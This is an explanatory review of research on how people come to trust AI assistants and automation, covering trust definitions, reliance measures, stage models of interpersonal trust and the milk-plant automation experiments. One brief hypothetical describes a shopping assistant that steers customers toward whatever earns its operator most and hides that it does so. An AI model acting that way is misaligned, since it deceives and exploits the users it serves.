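# How user trust in AI assistants forms and how it responds to errors

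## What does it mean to trust an AI assistant, and how is trust measured?

An AI assistant is a conversational program, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, that answers questions, drafts text and increasingly carries out tasks for its user. Psychologists, organisation researchers and specialists in human-computer interaction study how people come to trust such assistants and how experience and errors change that trust. The practical worry is that people may follow an assistant when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right. Most of the concepts come from older work on trust between colleagues and trust in industrial automation.

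In 2025, the television personality Kim Kardashian, who was trying to become a lawyer, told *Vanity Fair* that she photographs legal questions and gives them to ChatGPT. Asked whether it was a friend, she called it "a frenemy". According to Business Report (2025), she said that its answers had made her fail tests "all the time" and that she yells at it afterwards, but that she still relied on it for help.

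The interview was joking and nobody measured anything, but we can distinguish four things in it. She goes back to the assistant, which is continued use. She acted on particular answers in her tests, which is reliance. The word "frenemy" suggests that her liking for it is mixed. It is harder to tell whether she trusts it, because she may expect the next answer to be better, or she may go back because it is quick and nothing else is at hand.

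*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar situation in the laboratory. In the first experiment, students answered two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model instructed to argue for an assigned answer. For one group, the model argued for the wrong answer in the first four conversations, and the students saw the correct answer after each one. On the fifth question, 61% of them still adopted the model's answer. Yet they rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at an average of 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among students whose model had always been right. They also liked the model less than those students did.

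So these students reported low trust but still relied on the model a good deal. We can't infer anything from their continued use, because the experiment required five conversations. Guessing alone would have produced about 40% rather than 61%, since the fifth question was one the student felt especially unsure about. The bad record did reduce reliance, as the figure was 95% for the model that had always been right.

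### Trust, calibrated trust and overreliance

Most of this research borrows its definition of trust from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). The paper defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on the expectation that the party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor that party. It distinguishes being willing to take a risk from actually taking it. An employee may cooperate with a colleague they distrust because a manager would punish any betrayal, or because they have no alternative. Trust also differs from predictability. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but employees don't trust that boss enough to volunteer bad news.

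Mayer and colleagues trace trust to three beliefs about the other party: that it is competent in a particular domain (ability), wants to do the truster good (benevolence), and keeps to principles the truster finds acceptable (integrity). A shopping assistant might have good product knowledge (ability) but steer customers to whatever earns its operator most (a lack of benevolence) and hide that it does so (a lack of integrity). People also differ in their general propensity to trust, which matters most before they have any evidence about the other party.

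An error can therefore count against an assistant in more than one way, and users may not know which applies. The students whose model was always wrong gave nearly equal ratings to the explanation that it had made honest errors (5.7 out of 7) and to the true explanation, that it had been deliberately instructed to mislead (5.9).

Some philosophers regard trusting a machine as a category error, because trust involves beliefs about motives and commitments that a machine lacks. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) respond in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* that people can trust an assistant in a derived sense, through the people who built and tested it. They add that many users experience the relationship as one of trust while knowing that the assistant is not a moral agent. They distinguish trust in the assistant from trust in its developer, and trust based on competence from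 trust based on aligned interests. The philosophical objection matters little for studying how users behave, because Mayer and colleagues' definition requires only that the truster *perceive* the other party as acting with volition.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the assistant is on a given task. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to Muir's 1987 model of trust in decision aids. It also describes a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke, in which information about an expert system helped users calibrate their confidence in its reliability but barely changed their willingness to take its advice.

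Overreliance and underreliance describe behaviour. Overreliance is accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. A user can have calibrated trust and still overrely. Suppose an assistant answers nine out of ten tax questions correctly, and the user believes it is right 90% of the time. If the user cannot tell which answer is wrong and accepts all ten, their trust is calibrated but they have overrelied once. Whether accepting all ten was unwise depends on how much time and effort checking them would have taken.

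### What the measures record

Rating scales are the cheapest way to measure trust and the only direct way to measure an attitude. In *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models*, De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025) built a scale for chatbots and tested it on 1,000 Americans. They worked out its structure from the 521 who had tried a language model, and the items fell into two groups, which they named closeness and reliance. In the eight-item version the two correlated at .77, so a person who feels close to a chatbot will usually score high on reliance too. One item, which was kept in the final six-item scale, read "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine". The researchers suspect that people responded to the first clause and ignored the second, which reverses the meaning.

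Their "reliance" factor is also a self-reported attitude, not a measure of observed behaviour. Papers quite often mix up the labels for trust and reliance in this way. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, reports a correlation of .425 between "subjective trust" and following the AI's recommendations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same correlation and regression coefficients but calls the rating "subjective reliance".

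A correlation of .425 means that trust ratings account for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Even that may overstate the link. In *Show me the evidence*, the correlation was negative within the separate experimental conditions, at −.35 in two of the three. A correlation can reverse like this when the groups have different averages, though the identical figures could also be a reporting error. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests another reason for the weak link. Of the dimensions of trust it covers, only trust in the assistant's competence predicted whether people changed a decision after its advice. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students complained about AI's hallucinations and weak mathematics but relied on it anyway.

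The most common behavioural measure is whether people accept or reject advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used a two-step design in which participants answer alone, see the AI's advice, then answer again. Researchers can then compute the switch fraction (how often people change their answer) and the agreement fraction (how often their final answer matches the AI's), but neither accounts for whether the advice was right.

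Switch fraction and agreement rate don't measure whether a user can tell good advice from bad. In a hypothetical example, two users each initially disagree with an assistant on twelve two-option questions, and the assistant is right on six. The first user switches to the assistant's answer on exactly those six. The second also switches six times, three times to a right answer and three times to a wrong one. Both users have a switch fraction of 50% and end up agreeing with the assistant half the time, but they differ on two other measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a user who started out wrong switches to correct advice, and relative self-reliance is the share in which a user who started out right resists wrong advice. The first user scores 100% on both, and the second scores 50% on both.

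The simple count of overreliance includes users who had already made the same mistake before seeing the assistant's advice, even though the advice did not change their answer.

Shift of confidence measures changes in a person's confidence even when they don't switch answers. Jones and colleagues put confidence on a scale from −100 (certain of the opposite answer) to +100 (certain of the assistant's answer) and halved the change, so a student who goes from 60% sure of the opposite answer to 40% sure of the assistant's has moved 50 points. Results on this measure can differ from the rate of switching. For the model that had been wrong four times, the rate of switching was clearly above chance, but the 19-point shift in confidence was not statistically significant (p = .086).

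Both measures also mix trust in the source with the persuasiveness of the argument, because a user convinced by an argument might have believed it from anyone. In a later experiment by Jones and colleagues, the assistant argued against a correct answer that the student was confident in, and 42% gave way after a conversation, compared with 17% after a message that only named the other answer.

Researchers can measure trust by how much people check an answer before accepting it, which is called verification. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a chatbot's output, 11 in an article summary and 20 in travel advice, and scored 77 participants by how many errors remained in their finished work. They also logged clicks, scrolling and typing. In the travel task, heavy overreliers pasted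 text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while light overreliers pasted one to three times a minute and edited some of what they pasted. In a ranking task, some users showed doubt by pausing and questioning the chatbot further, but still adopted its wrong answer. The researchers had told everyone to use the chatbot, which must account for some of the pasting.

Records of ordinary conversations avoid that artificiality. However, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes, they show what a user typed next but reveal little about the user's private beliefs or later decisions. For example, a user who stops replying may have accepted the answer or gone to look it up.

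### Stated trust and delegation

Delegation means handing over a task, or part of one, along with some control over the result. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, measured it side by side with trust. Their 56 participants, mostly computer science students in Milan, watched seven short videos, answered a question about each and inspected an answer presented as the work of an AI. They rated their trust from 0 to 4, then said what they would do with a similar task in future: reject the AI's help, use it and verify the output, or delegate fully. These are the counts for all 392 trials:

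| Trust rating | Reject | Use and verify | Delegate fully |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 1 |
| 2 | 56 | 64 | 2 |
| 3 | 26 | 109 | 18 |
| 4 | 0 | 37 | 27 |

Intended delegation rose with trust (rank correlation .522). When a participant's trust was one point above their own average, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times higher (95% confidence interval 7 to 31). Much of this shift was from rejection to verification, however, and participants kept control in 79.3% of the trials with a trust rating of 3 or 4. At the top rating, only 27 of 64 choices were for full delegation.

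With each successive video, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation rose by about 22%, but trust showed no matching trend, so something other than trust also affected delegation. Chiatti and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory because the effects of learning, fatigue and growing comfort can't be told apart in their data.

The delegation choice in the study concerned a hypothetical future task and had no effect on the next trial, so participants never actually delegated anything. They also made the choice straight after rating their trust, which probably strengthened the link between the two. "Use and verify" could mean glancing at one clip or redoing the whole task. Chiatti and colleagues therefore propose recording *enacted* delegation in three parts: how much of the task the user hands over, what checking they do afterwards, and whether they take back control when something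 goes wrong. A user who hands over a lot and catches the mistake in time may be overseeing the assistant better than one who hands over little and never checks. The researchers have not yet tested the scheme, so how closely stated trust follows enacted delegation remains unknown.

### What would show that trust resists evidence

To show that users keep trusting an assistant despite its errors, a study must meet three conditions. The researcher must know that the assistant was wrong. The user must have noticed the error, because an unnoticed error gives them no disconfirming evidence, meaning evidence that the assistant is less reliable or less well-intentioned than they believed. The researcher must also measure trust or reliance before and after the error, with the same instrument and on questions of similar difficulty.

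Few designs meet all of these requirements. Liu and colleagues established overreliance by planting errors, but users who left an error in a travel plan may never have spotted it. Jones and colleagues came closer, because every student in their feedback group saw the model's known errors. Over the first four conversations, the always-wrong model's success rate when it disagreed with a student fell from 56% to 35%, so students did come to rely on it less. The rate rose to 61% on the fifth question, but students felt much less sure about that question than the earlier ones, so the rise alone cannot show that trust held firm. Students rated the model only at the end of the session, so their ratings cannot show whether trust changed.

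Two larger questions depend on defining and measuring trust correctly. The first is whether trust in an assistant forms in stages, as researchers have proposed for trust between people, who first weigh costs and benefits, then get to know the other party, and finally identify with it. The second is whether errors affect trust less once it has reached the last stage. To answer the second question, a study also needs to measure the user's stage before the error occurs.

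## In what stages does trust between people form?

Before the 1990s, most experiments on trust had two strangers play a simple game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and counted how often they cooperated. Trust in these games was a single quantity that rose or fell with the other player's moves. The stage models came from researchers who doubted that this could describe a marriage or a long business partnership. In *Trust dynamics and repair* (2017), an interview by Nicole Gillespie, the social psychologist Roy Lewicki recalls how he and Barbara Bunker came to believe that trust changes in kind as well as in amount as a relationship deepens. They developed their model by reflecting on their own relationships and the limited literature that existed, an approach he calls "very intuitive". Attempts to test the model came later.

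### Three versions of the model

*Business on a handshake* (Shapiro, Sheppard and Cheraskin, 1992) describes three bases of trust between business partners. Deterrence-based trust exists when a partner would lose more by cheating, through retaliation or the end of the relationship, than they would gain. Knowledge-based trust exists when one party knows the other well enough to predict what they will do. Identification-based trust exists when one party has adopted the other's preferences.

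Deterrence grows stronger when partners deal with each other repeatedly and in several areas of business, and when a cheat would lose standing among other professionals, which Shapiro and colleagues called "reputation as hostage". Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006), in their review of the field, *Models of Interpersonal Trust Development*, interpret this account as starting trust below zero, since the main concern at this point is to avoid being exploited. They also note that Shapiro and colleagues wavered over whether the three bases form a sequence.

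Lewicki and Bunker arranged the three types of trust into a sequence of stages, in a 1995 chapter and then in *Developing and Maintaining Trust in Work Relationships* (1996). They replaced deterrence with calculus-based trust, because people weigh the benefits of a relationship as well as the damage a partner could do, and kept the names of the other two types. In their model, every relationship begins with calculus-based trust, at zero or a little above, and some relationships then move on to the later stages. They adopted a definition of trust from the psychologists Boon and Holmes that concerns the other person's motives in a risky situation. It doesn't mention competence, which is one of the three beliefs on which Mayer and colleagues base trust.

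Rousseau, Sitkin and colleagues (1998), in *Not So Different After All*, distinguished only two forms of trust. Calculus-based trust comes from rational choice and from credible information about the other party's intentions or competence. Relational trust grows out of repeated dealings, first because the other party proves reliable and then because the two become attached. They left out deterrence because they saw trust as a substitute for control, not a kind of it. Their paper introduced a special issue of a journal, and they offered the scheme as a way to organise other people's work, not as a complete theory of how trust develops.

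| Model | Where trust begins | Forms of trust | How the forms relate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapiro and colleagues | Below zero, with a need for protection | Deterrence, knowledge, identification | Can coexist; only sometimes described as a sequence |
| Lewicki and Bunker | At zero or slightly above | Calculus, knowledge, identification | Successive stages |
| Rousseau and colleagues | Little trust and little distrust | Calculus, relational | The relational share grows as the calculative share shrinks |

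### One working relationship, from calculation to identification

Suppose an architect extending a client's kitchen hires a builder she has never worked with. She compares three quotes, holds back the last tenth of the payment until the work passes inspection, and knows that he gets most of his jobs through recommendations from local architects. Her trust is calculus-based, meaning that she expects him to do the job properly because doing it badly would cost him more than it saved.

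After five or six jobs, she knows things about him that aren't in any contract. He always underestimates the plastering by a week, and if he finds rot in a beam he rings her the same day. Lewicki and Bunker hold that a relationship moves to knowledge-based trust through repeated and varied contact like this, as people work together, talk, and watch how the other reacts in different circumstances. The contact has to be varied as well as frequent, so she would learn less from fifty identical kitchens than from five jobs that each went wrong in a different way.

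They even count the late plastering in his favour, since she can plan around it. Their own example is a colleague who says they will arrive at seven o'clock and reliably turns up at half past. This seems to conflict with the definition in Mayer and colleagues' paper, which separates trust from predictability. Knowing how late he will be makes it easier for her to work with him, but it is odd to say that she trusts him more for it.

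Most working relationships would stop at that stage. But suppose these two come to like each other, find that both would rather lose a client than cover up a bad foundation, and start a design-and-build firm under a joint name. While she is abroad, a client presses for cheaper insulation, and he refuses without calling her, as she would have done. He can act for her because she believes they want the same things, which is called identification-based trust. Shapiro and colleagues say that joint projects, a common name, a shared workplace and shared values all help to produce it.

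Lewicki and Bunker describe each transition as a change of frame. When trust moves from calculation to knowledge, the architect stops looking mainly for differences between herself and the builder, such as conflicting interests, and starts to notice what they have in common. When it moves from knowledge to identification, she goes beyond learning about him and builds a shared identity with him while keeping her own. Research on couples describes a related shift, in which each partner goes from seeking the best result for themselves to seeking the best joint result.

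Many relationships never leave the calculus stage, and Lewicki and colleagues list four reasons. The parties may not need anything more, as with a dry cleaner who does good work at a fair price. Law or regulation may already limit what can go wrong, as with a stockbroker. The parties may know enough about each other to see that the relationship has no future. Or one of them may already have broken the other's trust. Moving from knowledge-based to identification-based trust is harder still, because it takes strong positive feeling as well as knowledge, and a person can know a colleague extremely well without liking them or sharing their values. The diagram of the model shows "many" relationships reaching knowledge-based trust and "a few" reaching identification, but it gives no frequencies.

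### Parallel accounts: couples and managers

The psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna had already proposed a similar order for couples in *Trust in Close Relationships* (1985), with predictability first, then dependability, then faith. Muir later applied this scheme to machines. Predictability is consistency in how the partner behaves. Dependability is the belief that the partner is a reliable and honest person. Faith is the conviction that the partner will go on caring about one's needs, even in new situations. Past behaviour can support faith but can't establish it, so researchers describe this step as a leap.

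Rusbult and colleagues, who used the same three stages in 1999, argued that each is necessary for strong trust but that they overlap. They also proposed a mechanism and presented data for it. Someone who depends on a relationship becomes committed to it, so they put up with bad behaviour and make sacrifices. The partner sees this, trusts them more, and becomes more willing to depend on the relationship in turn. On this account, merely spending time together would not build trust in the same way.

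McAllister (1995), in *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*, applied the distinction between cognition-based and affect-based trust to the workplace in a field study of 194 managers and professionals. Cognition-based trust rests on beliefs about a colleague's reliability and dependability, which come from sources such as track record, professional credentials, and cultural or ethnic similarity. Affect-based trust rests on mutual care and concern. It grows when a colleague gives help that their job doesn't require and that brings no direct reward, because such help is hard to explain as self-interest.

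McAllister argued persuasively that cognition-based trust should come first, because a helpful act is evidence of good motives only once the helper has shown basic reliability. If a colleague with no track record offers to stay late and help, the offer may look like flattery or an attempt to impress, but it looks like kindness from someone who has met every deadline for a year.

The study could not confirm the order, though. It tested whether managers with high cognition-based trust in a colleague also reported high affect-based trust in that colleague, but this association would also appear if affection came first and led people to rate their friends as reliable. McAllister warned against treating affect-based trust as a higher level, and expected that, once mature, it might shape beliefs about reliability or persist without them.

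In all these accounts, trust starts with evidence about what the other person does and ends with a belief about what that person wants. The accounts differ on what the final form of trust consists of. Affection differs from identification, since one can be fond of a colleague without sharing their values. Rousseau and colleagues put both under relational trust, but McAllister, Lewicki and Chaturvedi measured them in 2006 and found that affect-based trust and identification-based trust were separate factors.

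### Does the sequence hold up?

Early measurements were fairly encouraging. In 1998 Lewicki and Stevenson wrote questionnaire items for the three types of trust and had people answer them about a good co-worker, the person they trusted most, a professional contact, and someone who had seriously violated their trust. Statistically, the items fell into three groups, as the model requires. Identification-based trust was highest for the most trusted person. For the professional contact, calculus-based trust was highest and identification-based trust was low. The results for knowledge-based trust were inconsistent. The three types also correlated fairly strongly with one another, so they seemed to be parts of something larger.

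The 2006 studies by McAllister, Lewicki and Chaturvedi, as the review reports them, complicated this account. The items meant to measure calculus-based trust mostly captured fear of being cheated, not the balance of costs and benefits that the theory describes. They also did not form a consistent measure across different kinds of relationship, so the researchers dropped the measure. A second study supported the other three types, knowledge-based, identification-based and affect-based trust. Without a working measure of calculus-based trust, nobody can show that relationships start with it and later move beyond it.

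By 2017 Lewicki had changed the model himself, but in a different direction. In *Trust dynamics and repair* he says that he and his colleagues had abandoned knowledge-based trust. He reasons that how well I know you affects how much I trust you, but that this knowledge is a feature of the relationship and not a kind of trust. He dropped it partly for that reason and partly because it had been the hardest component to measure. He kept calculus-based and identification-based trust, while saying that both needed more work. He had therefore dropped a type that the 2006 data supported and kept the one that they did not, which suggests that the data never settled which stages exist.

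He also gave up the idea that one form replaces another. When Gillespie asked whether calculus-based and identification-based trust are two ends of a scale, he answered that a relationship can have both at once. A stranger of the same nationality or profession may get some identity-based trust before any dealings. In a much closer relationship, he trusts his wife to look after their children but not to tidy his study, where she might throw out a half-written paper as rubbish. This view is much closer to that of Rousseau and colleagues, in which the mix of forms changes over time, than to a fixed sequence of stages.

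Another difficulty is that strangers often trust each other a good deal from the start. Lewicki and colleagues cite a survey in which MBA students with no shared history reported remarkably high trust in one another. They also cite a 1995 experiment by Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe in which people risked money on a stranger with little sign that they would get any back. Surgical teams and cockpit crews need "swift trust", which comes from clear roles, common professional standards and careful recruitment. McKnight, Cummings and Chervany attributed such early trust to a general disposition to trust, institutions that protect people from harm, and quick first impressions.

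The stage model can account for the institutional part of this as calculus-based trust, because a passenger who relies on airline regulation is in effect counting on deterrence. But first impressions and disposition involve no weighing of costs and benefits, so trust based on them doesn't fit that stage. If trust can start high for reasons like these, we can't infer from a high rating that someone has passed through the earlier stages.

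To test whether trust forms in stages, researchers would have to follow the same relationships long enough to see one form of trust give way to another, and very few have done so. Comparing a close friend with a professional contact isn't enough, because people may have trusted the friend in a different way since the first week. Laboratory games last about an hour and consist mostly of transactions, so they are unlikely to produce identification. In the third of the 2006 studies, which followed relationships over time, trust grew and the three surviving types predicted different outcomes. But trust would also grow if there were no stages. Mayer and colleagues' account predicts growth too, because the result of each act of trust feeds back into beliefs about ability, benevolence and integrity, and Lewicki and colleagues cite a 2005 study of interdependent teams that supports this.

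In a later study of firms, Gulati and Sytch (2008) found a period of ambivalence early in a relationship. They also found that similar organisations were better at turning a shared history into trust, so two pairs of partners with equally long histories may end up at different levels of trust.

Poor measurement has also kept results from accumulating. The 2006 review cites McEvily and Tortoriello, who surveyed 119 trust measures and found that researchers had used only 11 in more than one study. They judged just five of those suited to organisations to be carefully developed and well validated.

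I would put more weight on the content of the model than on its order.

### What happens when someone breaks trust

The stages are most useful for understanding violations of trust. In Lewicki and Bunker's model, trust can fall back as well as advance. They first compared this to snakes and ladders, with trust climbing slowly and sliding down after a breach, but decided the comparison was too simple for long relationships.

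Suppose the builder charges for better timber than he used. At the calculus stage, the definitions suggest that the architect would withhold the last payment and hire someone else. Her trust rested on the belief that he wouldn't profit from cheating, and he has shown otherwise. She would lose little, because she hadn't risked much. At the knowledge stage, another week's delay with the plastering wouldn't change her trust, because she already expected it. The false bill would surprise her, but she would have years of honest bills to weigh against it and might first ask whether his supplier had made a mistake.

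Researchers have made two opposite predictions about trust once people identify with each other. McAllister, drawing on Holmes and Rempel's work on couples, expected mature affect-based trust to resist evidence. A belief such as "this colleague genuinely cares about me" becomes part of a settled view of the other person, who then gets the benefit of the doubt in advance. The architect would decide that the bill was a clerical error. McAllister offered this as a qualification to his theory, not as one of his hypotheses.

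Speaking again from experience rather than research findings, Lewicki says in the 2017 interview that betrayal is most traumatic where trust is high and distrust is low. He says the victim is shocked and also loses face, because they see how naive they have been. He imagines that these relationships are the hardest to repair, and he recommends keeping some caution in even the healthiest relationships.

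The two predictions could both be true, because McAllister described how people interpret evidence they can still explain away, and Lewicki described what happens when they no longer can. If both are right, people who identify with a partner should be lenient about small or ambiguous lapses and severe about large, unmistakable ones.

The best long-term evidence that early trust protects against later disappointment comes from Robinson (1996), *Trust and Breach of the Psychological Contract*. Robinson surveyed 125 newly hired managers when they took the job, after 18 months and after 30 months. Those who had trusted their employer more at the start were less likely to report at 18 months that it had broken its promises. When they did report a broken promise, their trust fell less than that of managers who had started out with low trust. Unusually for this field, Robinson measured trust before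 the breach. But she measured it at hiring, before the managers had much chance to know the organisation or identify with it, so her results show that early trust can cushion later disappointment whatever its basis. We also can't tell whether the trusting managers overlooked broken promises or had better employers.

Research on forgiveness bears more directly on identification. In one study, 177 students recalled an offence by a co-worker in the previous four months. Half had to choose a co-worker who had helped to shape who they were, and half one with whom they only exchanged favours. The offences, mostly unreliability and rudeness, were similarly severe in both groups, but students who identified more with the co-worker had forgiven that person more (path coefficient .34). The most common reason for forgiving was friendship or closeness in the high-identification group and the need to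 get work done in the other. In a second study by the same researchers, 298 employees in the American car-sales industry answered three surveys, three weeks apart, about offences by their supervisors. Identification again predicted forgiveness, though more weakly (.17).

This evidence about trust has two limits. First, the researchers defined forgiveness as letting go of anger and other negative feelings, and they note that a person can forgive an offender while still doubting that they are trustworthy. Second, the students described a relationship after the offence had happened, and the offences employees reported were about a month old on average. Being unable to forgive a supervisor may therefore have caused some employees to stop identifying with them, rather than the reverse.

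Fulmer and Gelfand (2015), in *Trust after violations*, tested whether people treat members of their own group more leniently. In their first study, they gave 106 adults a story in which a man called Pat agreed to share the cost of supplies for a joint project, then paid only 90% or 20% of what he had promised. Pat was either a colleague or an employee of another firm. Average trust in him fell from 4.2 to 2.1 on a seven-point scale. People high on collectivism, who saw themselves as closely bound up with their groups, trusted a colleague significantly less after the large breach than after the small one. The size of the breach made no significant difference to their trust in an outsider, or to how much people low on collectivism trusted either a colleague or an outsider. Anger accounted for part of the effect, which was small. The interaction of collectivism, group membership and breach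 size explained an extra 2% of the variation in trust.

Their second study measured behaviour. Seventy-two students played 19 rounds of a trust game with a computer program that they believed was a student at their own university or another one. In each round they could send up to 100 coins, which the game tripled, and the program returned some of the total. It returned about half for the first four rounds. In rounds five to seven it kept 70–75% in the mild condition, returning 75–90 coins to a student who had sent 100, and 90–95% in the severe condition, returning 15–30. It then went back to returning half.

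Collectivist students who identified strongly with their university did not send significantly fewer coins after the mild violation by a fellow student. After the severe violation, the number of coins they sent fell further and faster. Their trust also recovered less afterwards, although that difference missed the usual threshold for significance (p < .10). Collectivist students who identified weakly with their university showed no such contrast between the mild and severe violations, nor did strong identifiers whose partner came from elsewhere.

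This pattern would fit if McAllister and Lewicki were each right about part of the range, but the evidence is thin. The study divided 72 students among four conditions and then into high and low on two traits, which left only a handful in each comparison. The students filled in the identification questionnaire after the game, so the violation could have affected their answers. They also identified with a university rather than with the partner, whom they knew only from four rounds of play, and nothing in the game gave them reason to think that he or she shared their values.

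Other research suggests that a good history may also matter more after a large violation. When people decided whether to reconcile with someone who had broken their trust, they gave more weight to the past relationship if the violation was large, and less weight to the chance that it would happen again. However, reconciling is a decision about behaviour, and people may do it with much less trust than before.

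Researchers have even less evidence about what happens months later. Lewicki complained in the same interview that studies of trust repair cover a short period after an apology or compensation and almost never establish whether trust returned to its earlier level. He wanted researchers to follow real couples, friends and colleagues through a breach of trust, with comparison groups.

Strong trust can also keep people from noticing mistakes. Lewicki and colleagues describe a 2004 study by Langfred of self-managing teams, where members who trusted each other highly were reluctant to monitor one another's work. When individuals also had a lot of autonomy, the team performed worse. Because they checked less, these members would have noticed fewer mistakes and had less need to explain them away.

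## Does trust in machines form in the same order?

In papers published in 1987 and 1994, the human-factors researcher Bonnie Muir proposed that people come to trust automated machines much as they come to trust each other. She borrowed the sequence that Rempel, Holmes and Zanna had described in couples, and predicted that an operator would first trust a machine because its actions were predictable, later because it seemed dependable, and finally out of faith.

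In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Lee (2020) explains how Muir redefined the terms. Predictability is how consistently the machine acts in a given situation. Dependability is how far an operator can count on the machine as a whole, beyond any one component. Faith is the expectation that the machine will perform in future situations for which the operator has no evidence. Muir combined these with three expectations that the sociologist Bernard Barber says we have of others: that the natural and moral order will persist, that people are competent in their roles, and that they will put our interests first when duty requires it.

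Faith lost much of its meaning when Muir applied it to machines, because it no longer concerned whether the other party cares. In Lee's version of Muir's questionnaire, the faith question is about how well a pump will "cope with other system states in the future", which operators can judge without considering whether the pump cares about them. So even if faith had come last, as Muir predicted, that would not have shown that operators identify with machines.

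### The milk plant experiments

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, tested the model on a simulated milk pasteurisation plant, where operators had to produce as much properly heated milk as possible. In Lee's reconstruction of the plant, milk below 70°C was recirculated and milk above 85°C was discarded. Operators could set the pump's speed by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. Some pumps missed the requested speed by a constant amount and others by an amount that varied at random, and the display could be wrong in the same two ways.

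The operators rated their overall trust in the pump, how predictable and dependable it was, and how much faith they had in it. The researchers then examined which of these beliefs best predicted overall trust as the operators gained experience. Faith was the best predictor at first, then dependability, then predictability, which is the reverse of the order Muir predicted.

This means that, early on, operators who trusted the pump more also tended to have more faith in it, not that operators began with a lot of faith. According to Lee, the study had only six operators, all male engineering students, so one or two unusual people could have changed which belief was most strongly linked to trust.

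Muir and Moray also report that trust in their experiments changed very little with experience, with a few exceptions, which leaves little growth for a stage model to explain. Trust depended mainly on how competent the pump seemed, and any sign of incompetence reduced it, even a fault that did not affect the plant's overall performance.

Lee repeated the experiment twice at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, first with male students from various subjects and then with male and female engineering students. Both times, Lee excluded students who let the plant run dry.

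| Study | Operators analysed | Best predictor of trust, from early to late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Muir's prediction | – | Predictability, dependability, faith |
| Muir and Moray | 6 | Faith, dependability, predictability |
| Lee, first replication | 9 | Dependability at all four points |
| Lee, second replication | 10 | Dependability twice, then faith, then dependability again |

I suspect dependability predicted trust so well partly because the questions used to measure the two were nearly the same. The dependability question was how far operators could count on the pump to do its job, and the overall trust question was how far they trusted the pump. In the first replication, answers to the dependability question alone accounted for 86% to 92% of the variation in trust. At two of the four points, predictability and dependability were also so closely correlated that the analysis couldn't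 properly separate them.

Operators in the original study also used the automatic controller less, about 12% of the time, compared with 64% and 27% in the replications. Someone who runs the pump by hand learns less about how well the controller works.

Only one result looks a little like Muir's sequence. In the second replication, faith was the best predictor at the end of training. Lee suggests that faith may grow out of a feeling of understanding the whole system. But at the next measurement, in the main part of the experiment, dependability was again the best predictor.

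The samples are too small to show what the true order is, or whether there is one. But Muir's model requires predictability to come first, and it did not in any of the three studies.

### Why trust in a machine can start high

Faith is a less surprising starting point given how people usually first encounter machines. An operator reads what a pump is for before seeing it move any milk, whereas couples rarely start with a description of each other. The operator has no record to judge the pump by, but knows that somebody designed it for this job and that an employer chose to install it. Trust at that point can only rest on expectation.

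The students in Lee's second replication were willing to rely on the automatic pump before they understood it. After first trying it, nine of the twelve said they had no confidence that they fully understood the pump system, yet nearly all the students wanted to use automatic mode for convenience and a higher score. About half later ran the plant by hand in the main sessions.

People may also expect automation to be nearly perfect. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) started from the observation that operators both overuse and underuse automated aids, and studied how trust affects students' reliance on them. Expecting near-perfection could cause both problems. People with this expectation have little reason to check the aid at first, so they rely on it too much. When it then makes a mistake they would have forgiven in a new colleague, they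 may stop using it even if it still does better than they would alone.

Reputation also gives people a reason to trust a machine they have never used. A new user may have heard that a product is good, or had a good experience with a similar one from another company.

Unlike a pump, a chatbot can make a good impression by talking. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, argue that people take fluent, coherent language as a sign of intelligence and reliability. Signs of empathy and quick, confident answers have a similar effect. Text also helps, because nobody seems to be watching or judging the user. They conclude that trust in chatbots is often higher, quicker to form and less well calibrated than trust in industrial automation.

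Some evidence supports part of this. McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, describe a 2021 meta-analysis by Kaplan and colleagues in which human-like features and human-centred language predicted trust in AI, as did its performance and reliability. Reliance on language models also often starts high and falls only with feedback. But Gulati and Oliver present an argument without new data, and their comparison with industry is complicated because factory operators get training, written procedures and certification, which most chatbot users don't. If chatbot users trust more readily, their lack of training could be the reason, whatever the effect of fluent language.

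### Stages in time and sources of trust

Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed studies of trust in automation published between 2002 and 2013 and divided trust into three layers (a scheme also described by McGrath and colleagues and by Lee). Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which varies with culture, age and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload and risk, and on the user's mood and self-confidence at the time. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the system, including its reputation and performance in use.

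These layers are mostly sources of trust, and all of them can operate at once. A nurse who has used the same dosage calculator for five years may trust it less when she is treating a child and the stakes are higher, but that doesn't mean she has gone back to an earlier stage. Hoff and Bashir describe a sequence only within learned trust, which they split into what people know before they use a system and what they learn while using it.

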